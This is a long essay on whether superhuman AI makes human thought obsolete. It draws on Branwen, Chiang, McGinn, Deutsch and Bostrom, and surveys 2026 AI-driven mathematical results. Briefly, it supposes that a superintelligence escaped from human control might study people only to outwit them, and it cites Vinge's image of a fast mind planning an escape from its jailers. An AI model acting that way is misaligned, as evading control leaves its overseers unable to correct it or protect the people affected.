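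This is a good argument that human thought is not enough, but not that it is useless. Newton went beyond Galileo and Kepler, but he started from their work. Somebody also has to choose what to measure. Exam results are a sensible goal for a teaching machine only if the exams test something worth knowing, and people set the exams. Silver and Sutton would let users choose the goal and give feedback along the way, so that a small amount of human data guides a large amount of independent learning. Human judgement would still be useful under that plan, though most earlier human writing might not be.

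Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build superintelligence with the methods that worked for games. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that it is worth 5 billion dollars. One of its investors describes the plan as "no pre-training, no human data" in Sequoia's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. The leading AI models of 2026 still start from human writing. If Silver's methods succeeded in a field such as law or history, that would be much better evidence that earlier human thought is obsolete than any number of wins at Go.

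That fact doesn't refute the obsolescence argument, because developers may need human writing to build superhuman machines but not afterwards. They already train models partly on text that other models wrote, and better models may write better text. Branwen expects the laboratories to keep wanting good human writing as a foundation, but this is a guess about engineering. Human thought is more likely to remain useful if it contains something that even a much better machine could not produce for itself.

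### What nobody can work out again

If every copy of a proof disappears, a capable enough mathematician or machine can prove the theorem again from its axioms, but what a particular person did or felt one afternoon in 1943 can't be derived from anything a machine could look up. Branwen compares this to holiday photographs. Nobody needs another picture of the Grand Canyon, which will still be there tomorrow. But if wild donkeys lay in wait on the trail to steal tourists' lunches, and somebody rounded them up and put them down a month later, a tourist's snapshot might be the only trace of them left.

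Much of human life is already missing from the text that language models learn from. Branwen noticed that 2024 models seemed to know about famous video makers mainly from what other people had written about them. Cultures that don't write much hardly appear in that text.

A calculation makes the difference between results and records clearer. It is an illustration, not a forecast. A stored result is worth at most the cost of getting it again, because a buyer who could find it afresh for less would do that. Suppose this cost is 1,000,000 dollars today and falls 13-fold a year. That is the rate at which the cost of reaching a fixed score on an AI test has fallen, as Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI. After three years the cost is

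1,000,000 ÷ 13³ = 1,000,000 ÷ 2,197 ≈ 455 dollars.

The stored copy is then worth at most 455 dollars. No amount of money can recover a lost diary, so the value of a surviving one has no such limit.

The figure of 455 dollars depends heavily on the rate. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At 4.7-fold throughout, the result would still cost about 9,600 dollars after three years. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price buyers pay per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models process so much more text to finish a task. On that measure the limit would stay at a million dollars. Test scores are also a rough proxy for discoveries, which may need laboratories as well as thought.

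Many irreplaceable records, such as most old shopping receipts, have little value, but it is hard to know in advance which ones somebody will need. Babylonian astrologers recorded eclipses because they took them for omens about their kings. Their theory was wrong, but astronomers have used the records to measure how much the earth's rotation has slowed over the past 2,700 years. The physics of tides predicts only part of the change, so a superintelligence would also need observations from the time to know how much there really was.

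### Evidence of what people want

Old writing would also be useful to machines meant to serve people, because they would need evidence of what people value, which can't be deduced from physics or logic. Novels, letters, court judgments and complaints to the council all provide such evidence, even when they are badly argued. For example, a 1650 pamphlet against religious toleration may be wrong throughout and still show what its author feared.

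A machine could learn things from earlier writing that it might miss by asking people or watching what they do, though for many purposes those methods would be better than reading Plato. People often don't know what they want until someone has described it to them, and a survey answer seldom shows what a person will regret twenty years later, which memoirs sometimes do. People also care about the dead. They carry out wills and argue about what the drafters of a constitution meant, and a machine could hardly help with either if nobody had kept the documents.

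Whether a superhuman machine would have any use for earlier human thought depends on the machine's purpose. A superintelligence that had escaped human control and had other aims might study people only to predict or outwit them, and would have no reason to continue once they were gone. I. J. Good's proviso that the machine be docile therefore matters here too, although he was writing about inventions rather than the use of earlier thought.

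Choosing the right texts would be difficult in any case. In *Writing For The AIs* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the American blogger Scott Alexander recalls meeting a man with good connections at major companies. The man planned to train AIs on hundreds of great works of literature and ethics, from the Torah to *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit's book on ethics and personal identity. Alexander spent half an hour telling him why this was a bad idea. The man still intended to do it and invited Alexander to recommend books, but Alexander could not think of any.

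### Writing for AI readers

If machines can use some human writing, people might want to produce more of it. In *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, a January 2025 column, the economist Tyler Cowen advises writers to treat AI systems as part of their audience, because the systems can learn from their work and will pass some of it on to the many people who now ask them questions. He also suggests being nice to AI systems because they have picked up human norms about returning favours, though he calls this conjecture. He says writers could also gain "some kind of intellectual immortality", since human readers eventually forget almost every writer, but an AI that had digested a writer's work could explain the writer's views on a topic to the writer's great-grandchildren.

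Branwen has larger hopes. *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, an essay by Dan Kagan-Kans in The American Scholar, quotes him as saying that people who write are "voting on the future of the shoggoth". A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and a joking name for an AI that nobody understands. Branwen reasons that today's systems will help generate training material for later ones, so a text included early could alter everything that follows. He also thinks a superintelligence might one day recreate individual people from the writing they left.

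Branwen advises writers to skip anything a model could have produced, such as summaries of documents or opinions about the news, and to write about their odd experiences, obsessions and mistakes. His ideal text would be an account, in an African language that hardly appears online, of a farmer putting up a fence. It would cover the materials the farmer rejected, what broke, and how the village gossips who had been watching him ended up helping him finish.

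Branwen concedes much to the obsolescence argument. He largely gives up on human summaries of what is already known, and allows that better models might leave people with nothing to contribute except findings from the frontier of research and facts that nobody has recorded.

Alexander is pleased when an AI refers people to one of his old posts, but he expects that within a few years it will review the evidence just as well without him. He sees even less point in trying to persuade future machines. His essay in favour of atheism would barely affect an AI that averages everything ever written about religion, and a superintelligence that thinks the question through for itself would go far beyond anything the essay could add. He also expects companies to train their models to be neutral on religion because it is a sensitive subject, whatever the texts say.

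He has no practical objection to machines recreating writers, but the idea gives him the creeps, and he doesn't want to end up as "an ape in some transhuman zoo". The possibility that his writing might shift an AI towards his own values appeals to him more, until he asks which values those would be. An AI that thought of consulting people would presumably already have the basic ones, such as fairness. Beyond those, he isn't sure he should have a say in how people live in the year 3000.

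For Kagan-Kans, the dispute comes down to whether early influence on AI compounds or becomes diluted as the machines get smarter, which nobody knows. The blogger Sean Goedecke falls between the two camps. He writes to get his ideas into the training data so that models will share them with human readers, but he agrees with Alexander that trying to shape the personality of future AIs is pointless.

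Alexander's objection works well against essays that argue for something, because a better mind can check the argument and then find a stronger one. It works much less well against testimony. A superintelligence might understand the case for atheism better than anyone who has written about it, and still have to rely on people who lost their faith to learn what that was like.

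## If machines make discoveries people cannot follow, what is left for human thinkers?

People might have nothing left to add to physics or medicine even if machines needed human testimony. The American science fiction writer Ted Chiang imagined scientists in that position in a one-page story that *Nature* published in June 2000. The story is written as an editorial in a future scientific journal that last received a report of original research 25 years earlier.

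The superior minds in the story are "metahumans", not machines. Their parents chose a gene therapy for them before birth. Metahumans share their findings through a digital link that ordinary brains cannot use, and human journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant readers. Some human scientists have given up, and the rest have turned to hermeneutics, the interpretation of texts or other artifacts whose meaning is not plain.

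They practise it in three ways. Some decipher metahuman publications, and recent experiments have confirmed one reading of ten-year-old work on the genetics of tissue compatibility. Others take metahuman devices apart to learn the physics behind them, not to make rival products. The most speculative researchers observe metahuman laboratories from a distance. They are arguing about neutrinos from a particle collider under the Gobi Desert, which they detect with a portable metahuman instrument they don't understand either.

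This is closer to ordinary science than it sounds, because an interpreter who has misread a metahuman paper will make predictions that fail. In *Science as Hermeneutics*, a blog post about the story, a theoretical physicist describes already doing something similar. Physicists can use Feynman diagrams to calculate how particles scatter, but the method is inefficient, so they look through the answers for patterns that would allow a shortcut. The diagrams already contain every pattern, but not in a usable form. Some mathematicians now do this kind of work on proofs that machines have written. The physicist has an advantage over Chiang's scientists because people invented Feynman diagrams and know why they work.

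Critics in Chiang's story call the interpreters' work a waste of time, and compare it to a Native American research programme on smelting bronze when European steel tools were readily available. The narrator replies that the comparison would be more apt if humans were competing with metahumans, but that they are not competing in an economy of abundance. The narrator adds that human culture is in no danger of assimilation or extinction.

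That reply shows only that the research does no harm, but smelting bronze could be harmless and still pointless. The narrator's better answers are that interpretation adds to what humans know and that humans may notice uses that metahumans overlook. For example, a treatment that gradually raised an adult's mind to the metahuman level might never occur to people born with such minds. The comparison is also slightly off, since the interpreters are studying the steel rather than reinventing an inferior metal. Still, Chiang called the story "Catching crumbs from the table", which suggests that he was less cheerful than his narrator.

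### Faster minds and different minds

Chiang assumes that humans can't keep up. Whether real people would fall so far behind depends on how the superior minds differ from human ones. Vernor Vinge distinguished two possibilities in 1993.

A weakly superhuman mind would think as people do, only faster. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. In one week of the jailers' time, the prisoner would have about 19,000 years to plan an escape.

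A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind from a human mind, and Vinge argued that speed can't make up for the difference. He asked readers to imagine running a dog's mind very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" In the version he gave to NASA, he added that cleverly rewiring the dog first might change the result. He admitted that strong superhumanity is hard to describe, but he expected such minds to exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows and to copy and merge parts of themselves.

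Under weak superhumanity, people could still understand any single idea. A slow human mind could learn whatever a fast one had worked out, and learning is usually much quicker than discovery. Students learn in a year the calculus that Newton and Leibniz took many years to develop. But if machines did a million years of research every year, people could learn only a tiny fraction of the results. Most people are already in roughly that position with most of science.

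Only strong superhumanity threatens to put discoveries permanently out of people's reach. The dog example shows that no amount of speed turns a lower kind of mind into a human one, but it doesn't show that there is a kind of mind as far above people as people are above dogs.

### Are some truths closed to human minds?

The British philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that some truths are beyond human understanding. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys cannot grasp the idea of an electron, but electrons still exist, and McGinn saw no reason why people should be able to understand everything real.

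A creature might also notice a problem that it could never solve. McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could wonder why ice melts, but it could never think of atoms. He believes people are in the same position when they wonder how the brain produces consciousness. They can observe their experiences by looking inward, but this doesn't show them how the experiences depend on neurons, and examining a brain shows them only the neurons. McGinn is sure that consciousness has a natural explanation and that people can't reach it.

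McGinn has to assume that the world is a certain way whether or not anyone can conceive of it, which most scientists would accept. He also has to make an assumption that is much harder to establish, that people's ability to form concepts has fixed limits which better notation, instruments and teaching can't stretch far enough. He concedes that a long record of failure is suggestive at most, and mentions that John Locke, in the seventeenth century, thought the true science of matter was forever beyond human reach and now seems to have been wrong.

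Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses two senses of "understanding", having a true theory of something and being able to make intuitive sense of that theory. Physicists can use quantum mechanics to predict the behaviour of particles very accurately without grasping how a particle could be in two places at once. McGinn's evidence is that the link between brain and mind seems eerie and baffling. At best, this shows that people will never find the true theory intuitive, though they might still discover it. Vlerick and Boudry argue only that McGinn hasn't found a limit to human thought, and don't claim that there is none.

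Their distinction helps in thinking about machines. Suppose a machine produced the true theory of consciousness as a set of equations. People could test the theory, teach it and use it to design better anaesthetics, and still find consciousness as strange as ever. Henry Kissinger would have said the world had grown more mysterious, whereas Vlerick and Boudry would say people had gained knowledge. Vlerick and Boudry seem right as long as people can connect the equations with one another and with the rest of what they know. Someone who only reads off the machine's answers can't make those connections, and doesn't understand consciousness in either sense.

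David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, thinks people can understand anything that any mind can. He argues as follows in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), though he leaves the third step unstated.

1. All thinking is computation.
2. Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate the computations of any other.
3. The human brain is a computer of this sort.
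4. So people can think anything that a machine can think, unless they run out of speed or memory, and technology can supply both.

Deutsch is talking about machines that can create new explanations, which in 2019 he thought no AI could do. He holds that the only way to create them is to guess and then criticise the guesses. Our distant ancestors were already doing this when they learned to make fire by working out what each of their elders' actions was for. No other living ape can copy complicated new behaviour in this way. So for Deutsch, people have an ability that Vinge's dog lacks, but a superintelligence would have no further ability of that sort.

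The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggested that people might be no more able to understand some parts of reality than chimpanzees are to understand quantum theory. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* supports this view on the grounds that natural selection designed people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. But physicists have learned a great deal about black holes, so the purpose brains evolved for is a poor guide to what they can do.

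One weakness in Deutsch's argument is that carrying out a computation is not the same as understanding it. With enough paper and far more than a lifetime, a person could do by hand every calculation that AlphaGo Zero makes before placing a stone, and still have no idea why the resulting move was excellent. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* makes a similar point about a remark of Einstein's that Deutsch likes to quote, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." The pencil helped Einstein because he could take the important results back into his head and reason with them. The commenter accepts that someone whose brain slowly merged with better hardware might come to understand anything. But the upgraded person still couldn't explain it to their earlier self, any more than an adult can explain to a kindergartner what group theory has to do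 with semiconductors.

So Deutsch could be right that people with unlimited time and the ability to rebuild their brains can understand anything, even if people with ordinary brains and eighty years to live cannot follow some discoveries. McGinn's position is difficult to test, because anyone who could fully state a truth supposedly closed to human minds would show that it wasn't.

A lot may depend on how well machines explain their discoveries. Chiang's metahumans write for one another, and their human readers get only cryptic translations. But a machine that was better at physics than any physicist might also be better at teaching it, and difficult ideas often become easier once somebody finds a good way to explain them. Few people understood general relativity when Einstein published it in 1915, but undergraduates now take courses in it.

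### How to live

If people did fall behind, scholars would need a reason to carry on, and D. Graham Burnett, a historian of science at Princeton, thinks they have one. In *Will the Humanities Survive Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay for The New Yorker, Burnett (2025) describes giving Google's NotebookLM the 900 pages of readings for his course on the history of attention and asking it for a podcast. He first graded the result an A-minus, but raised it to an A when the two synthetic presenters connected Kant's theory of the sublime with a Volvo advertisement. He predicts that within five years it will make little sense for historians to write traditional monographs, because machines will produce them endlessly and nobody will read them.

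Burnett finds this exhilarating. He thinks that humanities professors, envious of the sciences, spent about seventy years piling up facts about texts and neglecting the questions that make the texts matter: "How to live? What to do? How to face death?" He argues that research cannot settle these questions because they are "the work of being, not knowing". One of his students, though, felt crushed and couldn't see what to do with his life if machines could do everything faster. Another replied that AI was a tsunami but could not touch her "me-ness".

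The forecast about monographs, which has until 2030 to come true, seems too sweeping for books that depend on unscanned papers, since somebody has to find them. Burnett's main argument also proves less than he wants. Nobody can face death for someone else, but that is as true of priests and friends as of machines, and people have always gone to priests and friends for help with it. If a machine gave better advice than Montaigne, people would still have to live and die for themselves, but they might stop reading him. After talking to a chatbot for Burnett's class, one of his students told him she didn't think anyone had ever paid such pure attention to her thinking.

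Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to ranking machines above people. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recalls asking the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio at a 2023 conference how a system with no self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She worries that the word "superhuman" makes people lose sight of what they care about in themselves as humans.

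She is right that being better than people at a task doesn't make something more than human. A crane isn't more than human because it can lift a bus. But dropping the word wouldn't remove the difficulty, because a machine with no feelings could still produce physics that nobody could follow. Her description of AI systems as tools that answer the questions people choose to ask has also quickly become outdated, now that agents carry out long projects on their own. Her argument gives people a reason not to think less of themselves if machines overtake them, but it doesn't help them decide what to do with their time.

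### When nobody needs the effort

Nick Bostrom considers that problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024). Older utopias were mostly about having enough. The Independent's report on the book gives the example of a mythical land where the walls were made of sausages and the sky rained cheese, and suggests that a full refrigerator more or less provides this. Bostrom asks what would happen if people developed superintelligence safely and used it well. The result would be a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort serves no practical purpose.

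He distinguishes deep redundancy from mass unemployment, which he calls shallow redundancy. People without jobs could still get fit, bring up children and learn Italian, and a culture that took leisure seriously might suit them well. Under deep redundancy, these activities lose their practical point too. Nobody would have to exercise if tiny robots in the bloodstream could strengthen their muscles, or study if a machine could put knowledge straight into their brain.

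Calum Chace, who reviewed the book, finds a solved world implausible because in the past every solution has revealed several new problems. That may well continue, but people would be just as redundant if machines were also better at solving the new problems.

Bostrom thinks a good deal would remain for people. They could still enjoy themselves, pay attention to beautiful things, and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves goals, as golfers do, and choose ones that rule out help. A woman who wants to prove Pythagoras's theorem unaided, for example, can't have a machine do it for her. Other people can also give someone a purpose. If a man's grandmother hoped that he would remember her, a machine can't do that for him. These are all good reasons to think, but the unaided proof would teach nobody else anything, so on this account thinking would survive mainly as a pastime or as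 a tie to other people.

In their November 2026 Nautilus essay, Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer think that science was never only about useful results, and that scientists also want to understand. They compare science with pastimes. A Bugatti could cover the distance of a marathon in about 12 minutes. Sebastian Sawe took 1 hour, 59 minutes and 30 seconds in London, and nobody watching thought that cars made the race pointless. Quartz watches have kept better time than mechanical ones since 1969, but Swiss firms still sell mechanical watches, some with an elaborate device that only shows off the watchmaker's skill.

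They also ask what would happen if aliens landed who already knew everything that scientists hope to discover. People would have to learn to communicate with the aliens and then study what they knew, which might take generations. Some of that knowledge might not overlap with human knowledge at all, and people would have to debate what that meant. This scenario resembles Chiang's hermeneutics but is more optimistic.

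The aliens are a more encouraging comparison than the watches. The Swiss industry survived quartz only after heavy losses, by selling watches as ornaments, and a science that survived in the same way would matter to very few people. A runner wants to cover 26 miles on foot, which a car can't do for him. But an astronomer, though she may enjoy working out what dark matter is, also wants to know the answer, and a machine might be able to tell her.

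### Choosing to know less

Henry Oliver (2026), a literary critic, gives a much sharper example of this difficulty in *AI and the future of the humanities*. He had read that eighteenth-century moralists other than Adam Smith seldom used the phrase "self-command", and doubted it. He spent about 45 minutes questioning Claude and GPT-6 Astra, with follow-up questions about other thinkers and *Sense and Sensibility*, rather than searching old books himself or looking for scholars who had already done so. He came away a little depressed, because he could see that AI was going to dominate this kind of work.

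People who defend the humanities usually reply that readers want to know what other people think. Oliver wants that to some extent, but when he asks how writers used a phrase between 1750 and 1800, he also wants the truth. He asks "for how long will we be able to choose not knowing" if people have to choose between learning less of the truth from human work and more from AI.

This worry doesn't depend on anyone being lazy or greedy. The more a historian cares about getting things right, the stronger her reason to ask the machine. If she refuses on principle, she will leave her readers with mistakes she could have caught in an afternoon. Doing her main research by hand and using AI only for minor matters wouldn't avoid the problem. Every project raises far more side questions than one person has time to research properly, so she would still rely on AI for much of what she knows. Oliver imagines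 a group of scholars who work entirely without AI, and expects their work to go out of date much faster than everyone else's. He points out that even people who kept riding horses needed oats that came into town by rail.

His argument also exposes a gap in the reply that Chiang's narrator gives to the bronze-smelting objection. Humans and metahumans may not be competing for food or money, but even amid abundance, time a person spends answering a question one way can't be spent answering it another way.

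Scholars could try to protect their work by keeping archives out of AI training data. Oliver dislikes the idea because he thinks knowledge is for everyone. He is already bothered that the British Library hasn't scanned some important collections, and he asks why an ambitious teenager in Newcastle shouldn't be able to read Nelson's papers online.

People who consult machines needn't abandon human work. Oliver mostly uses Claude to find things to read, and ends up looking at more scholarly papers. People may also need human work to check what machines tell them. A reader who doubts what Claude reports about "self-command" can open the books, but if nobody can follow a discovery, checking it would require experiments or other machines. A person can also learn from a machine that something is true without learning why, which leaves some thinking to do. These are reasons to keep thinking after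 getting the machine's answer, not to turn it down, and Oliver's worry still applies to anyone who had hoped to make a living by finding the answer first.

Oliver expects less scholarship and more criticism. He thinks that finding out what people said in the past will seldom be worth paying for by itself, but that people will always want to discuss books with other people. Whether this makes criticism safe from machines depends on what readers want from it. If there is a truth about whether *Middlemarch* is better than *Emma*, then by Oliver's own argument readers should ask whoever is most likely to know it, which might be a machine. Readers who want to hear how another person took the book won't care that a machine is more accurate.

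### The Crow after the buffalo

Scholars who give up competing with machines might find that words such as "discovery" no longer mean much. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the American philosopher Jonathan Lear studied a people to whom something like this happened. An editorial in the magazine *The Point* has applied his book to AI.

Plenty Coups was the last chief of the Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains. Late in life he told his story to a white writer, Frank Linderman, but he would not talk about anything that happened after the buffalo had gone and the Crow had moved to a reservation. "After this nothing happened," he said. Yet in those years he had married and had testified before Congress several times. The philosopher Jonathan Lear argues that the Crow had lost the way of life that allowed events to mean anything to them.

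His main example is counting coups. A Crow warrior won honour by striking an enemy fighter with a special stick, taking a living enemy's weapons, or stealing a horse tied up in an enemy camp. On the reservation, the authorities outlawed war between tribes and treated stealing a neighbour's horse as a crime. Young men still used the phrase, but they could no longer do what it had meant. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, told Linderman that she was trying "to live a life that I do not understand".

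The Point's editors fear that "merit" could also lose its meaning once people can't tell, or no longer care, whether a person or a machine did the work. A closer parallel for scholars is the "original contribution to knowledge" that universities expect from doctoral students. If machines reached every result first, students could keep writing theses and examiners could keep passing them, but the requirement would be only a formality.

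The comparison fails in some important ways. The Crow lost their way of life because of conquest and the slaughter of the buffalo, but nobody has conquered scholars or outlawed thinking. Counting coups also required an enemy. Being first to discover something is just as fragile, because it depends on what everybody else has done, but people can understand a proof no matter how many others, human or machine, understood it before them.

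The Point's editors think the comparison is misleading because it is too hopeful. The Crow kept the imagination and practical reason they needed to build new customs, some of which preserved a connection with the old ones. The editors argue that some technologists want to leave those faculties behind. But they also think there is still time to decide what AI should be used for, whereas Plenty Coups had no way to stop or even slow what was happening to his people. They recommend places where people can practise thinking for themselves by reading and talking without AI, such as a programme of reading groups in the Catskill Mountains.

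## What did mathematics show in 2026, when machines overtook people at proving theorems?

In 2026 machines became better than nearly all mathematicians at proving theorems, which many mathematicians had regarded as the main part of their job. This is the closest thing so far to a test of the claim that intellectual history would end, because a proof is either valid or not and the change happened within months.

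With Claude's help, Pagel counted how many famous open problems on a Wikipedia list had been solved in each year since 2015. Until 2025, about three were solved a year, none with AI. In 2026 ten were solved, and Pagel adds three more that were not yet on the list. AI had a part in all 13. The count is rough because volunteers decide what goes on the list, but that can hardly explain such a large increase.

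### The results, from May to November

In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial formula can be reversed by another. Most mathematicians had expected both conjectures to be true. Howlett reports in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that the second disproof fitted into a tweet. It came days before the field's largest congress, where Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA, said on 24 July that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices".

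The first of the year's two most famous results came on 8 September. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven "Millennium Prize" problems, and people had solved only one since. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes how 10,000 AI agents, directed by mathematicians at OpenAI, solved another. It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and which forecasters use to predict the weather. Nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth must always stay smooth. The agents found one that doesn't, because the equations produce an infinite quantity. Mathematicians call this a singularity, the sense of the word that Ulam borrowed in 1958. Physicists don't expect this to happen in real water.

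The work took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). If every agent ran for the whole time, their combined running time was about a century. OpenAI's researchers still carried ideas between teams of agents, which one researcher compared to a bumblebee cross-pollinating flowers. The company also admitted that it had focused on this problem after hearing that other mathematicians were taking a similar approach, though it said it had not seen their work. One of those mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, posted a stronger result with Alpöge in November, in which nothing outside the fluid drives the breakdown.

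On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that they fall into 372 groups and that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about one in eleven of these problems, none of which people had solved before. Dent (2026) notes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service.

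Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,628. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the true count can stray from the predicted one. For example, Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that, if the hypothesis holds, the error at one million must be less than 550. Bernhard Riemann himself stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. He conjectured that, apart from some "trivial" exceptions, all the points where this function equals zero lie on a single line.

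Almost nobody had doubted this, since computers had already checked the first 12 trillion of these points. But the proof came surprisingly early. A month before, Tao had publicly guessed that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together in about 2050.

### Trusting a proof that nobody has read

Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 files written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, but no ordinary paper setting out the argument. One day later, the groups who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of formal mathematics, declared full confidence in the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks.

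1. *The statement is right.* Mathlib already contained a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had vetted it carefully.
2. *The archive compiles.* Dozens of people ran it on their own computers without errors.
3. *It proves the right statement.* Two separate programs compared the theorem at the end of the archive with the version in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. *The proof is valid.* Several proof checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted an exported copy. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs of their own reliability.

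The third check matters because without it a machine could produce a flawless proof of a slightly different statement. People need to understand only the statement and its definitions, and can leave the 17 million lines to the checkers. They can be more certain of the Riemann hypothesis than of many results in journals, but they understand much less about why it is true. Henry Kissinger feared that AI would leave people in this position.

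### What became of earlier proofs

If earlier human thought were going to lose its value, it should have done so first in mathematics. Machines did take away some of its value there, but unevenly.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis fared worst. It concerned a puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for each of *n* variables can satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination always works, but each extra variable doubles the number of combinations. Thirty variables allow about a billion, and sixty allow about a billion billion. In 1999 the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, where *c* is some fixed number above zero. A clever method might need far fewer steps than trying every combination, but the number would still grow exponentially.

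On 26 October OpenAI announced a method that does. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm replaces *c* with a quantity that behaves like log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*), which shrinks towards zero extremely slowly as *n* grows. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has fewer than 2^300 atoms, so nobody will ever solve a real puzzle faster this way.

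The refutation still matters because many other results assumed the hypothesis. For instance, researchers had shown that if it was true, the obvious way of searching a network for *k* people who all know one another was essentially the best possible. Gasarch and two colleagues had just published a book of such results, which Fortnow calls badly timed. Each argument in the book still shows that a fast method for one problem would yield a fast method for 3-SAT, but that is no longer a reason to believe that the first problem has no fast method. Fortnow points out that the conclusions may still be true, but they will need other support.

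The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had the opposite effect, making earlier work more valuable. For a century mathematicians had been proving theorems that assumed the hypothesis was true. On 20 November a machine's proof made those theorems unconditional, including Schoenfeld's limit of 550.

In the classification of finite simple groups, machines reused old work and repaired it. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same. Finite groups break down into simple ones, much as molecules do into atoms. The classification lists all the simple ones, which form several infinite families plus 26 exceptions. The proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, so hardly anyone has ever known all of it.

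Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to rewrite the proof in 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the mistakes they found were trivial, such as misprints or errors in tables, but they had to depart notably from the published record in 34 places. The most serious case concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a step in the proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues write on the project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, that they found a problem in a published argument and took a different route. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026)
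says that the theorem was true even though its proof was wrong.

The agents followed the plan of the original human proof of the classification, and could hardly have finished in 24 days without it. Readers can now rely on the Lean version instead of the old articles for assurance that the theorem is true, but those who want to know how the argument goes will still prefer the articles' 15,000 pages of mathematical prose to 43 million lines of code.

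In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn against rushing to formalize mathematics. They are experts on Lean and mostly hopeful about AI. They think a coordinated effort could greatly expand what mathematicians can explore, but a careless one would probably do lasting damage.

In 2026, people's proofs mostly held up, but their guesses about what was true were less reliable than they had thought. The great classification contained errors but no fatal ones, while the conjectures of Erdős and of Impagliazzo and Paturi, as well as the Jacobian conjecture, all turned out to be false. Many researchers also thought that the number of steps needed to multiply large matrices, which are tables of numbers, might grow only a little faster than the square of the table's width. In November OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4, not 2.

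The machines' proofs also led to new human work. Within two days of the announcement about 3-SAT, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler refutation, giving up the best possible speed to make the idea easier to see. Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's to understand the result. By contrast, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which reports a refutation by an internal Claude model, carries the label "Human understanding: some parts" on the site that hosts it. O'Donnell took a couple of days to produce a proof that people can follow, while Chiang's fictional interpreters spent years on similar work and got little from it. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, another specialist, will now study OpenAI's proof in partnership with the company.

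### "Forevermore dethroned"

Many mathematicians took all this as a loss. After the September result, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote that he did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. He described people as "forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes him, and describes a talk that Ken Ono, who had left academia for Axiom Math, gave in Berkeley two days after the announcement. Ono told about 150 students and researchers that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. They were angry and interrupted every slide with questions.

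Aaronson's claim about need is probably right, but Tao worries that people will lose what they learn from struggling with a problem, which the answer alone doesn't teach. He compares AI to a machine that lifts the weights for you at the gym. The comparison works well for students, who can still be told to solve problems for practice, but it is less comforting for researchers, who were employed because someone needed the problems solved.

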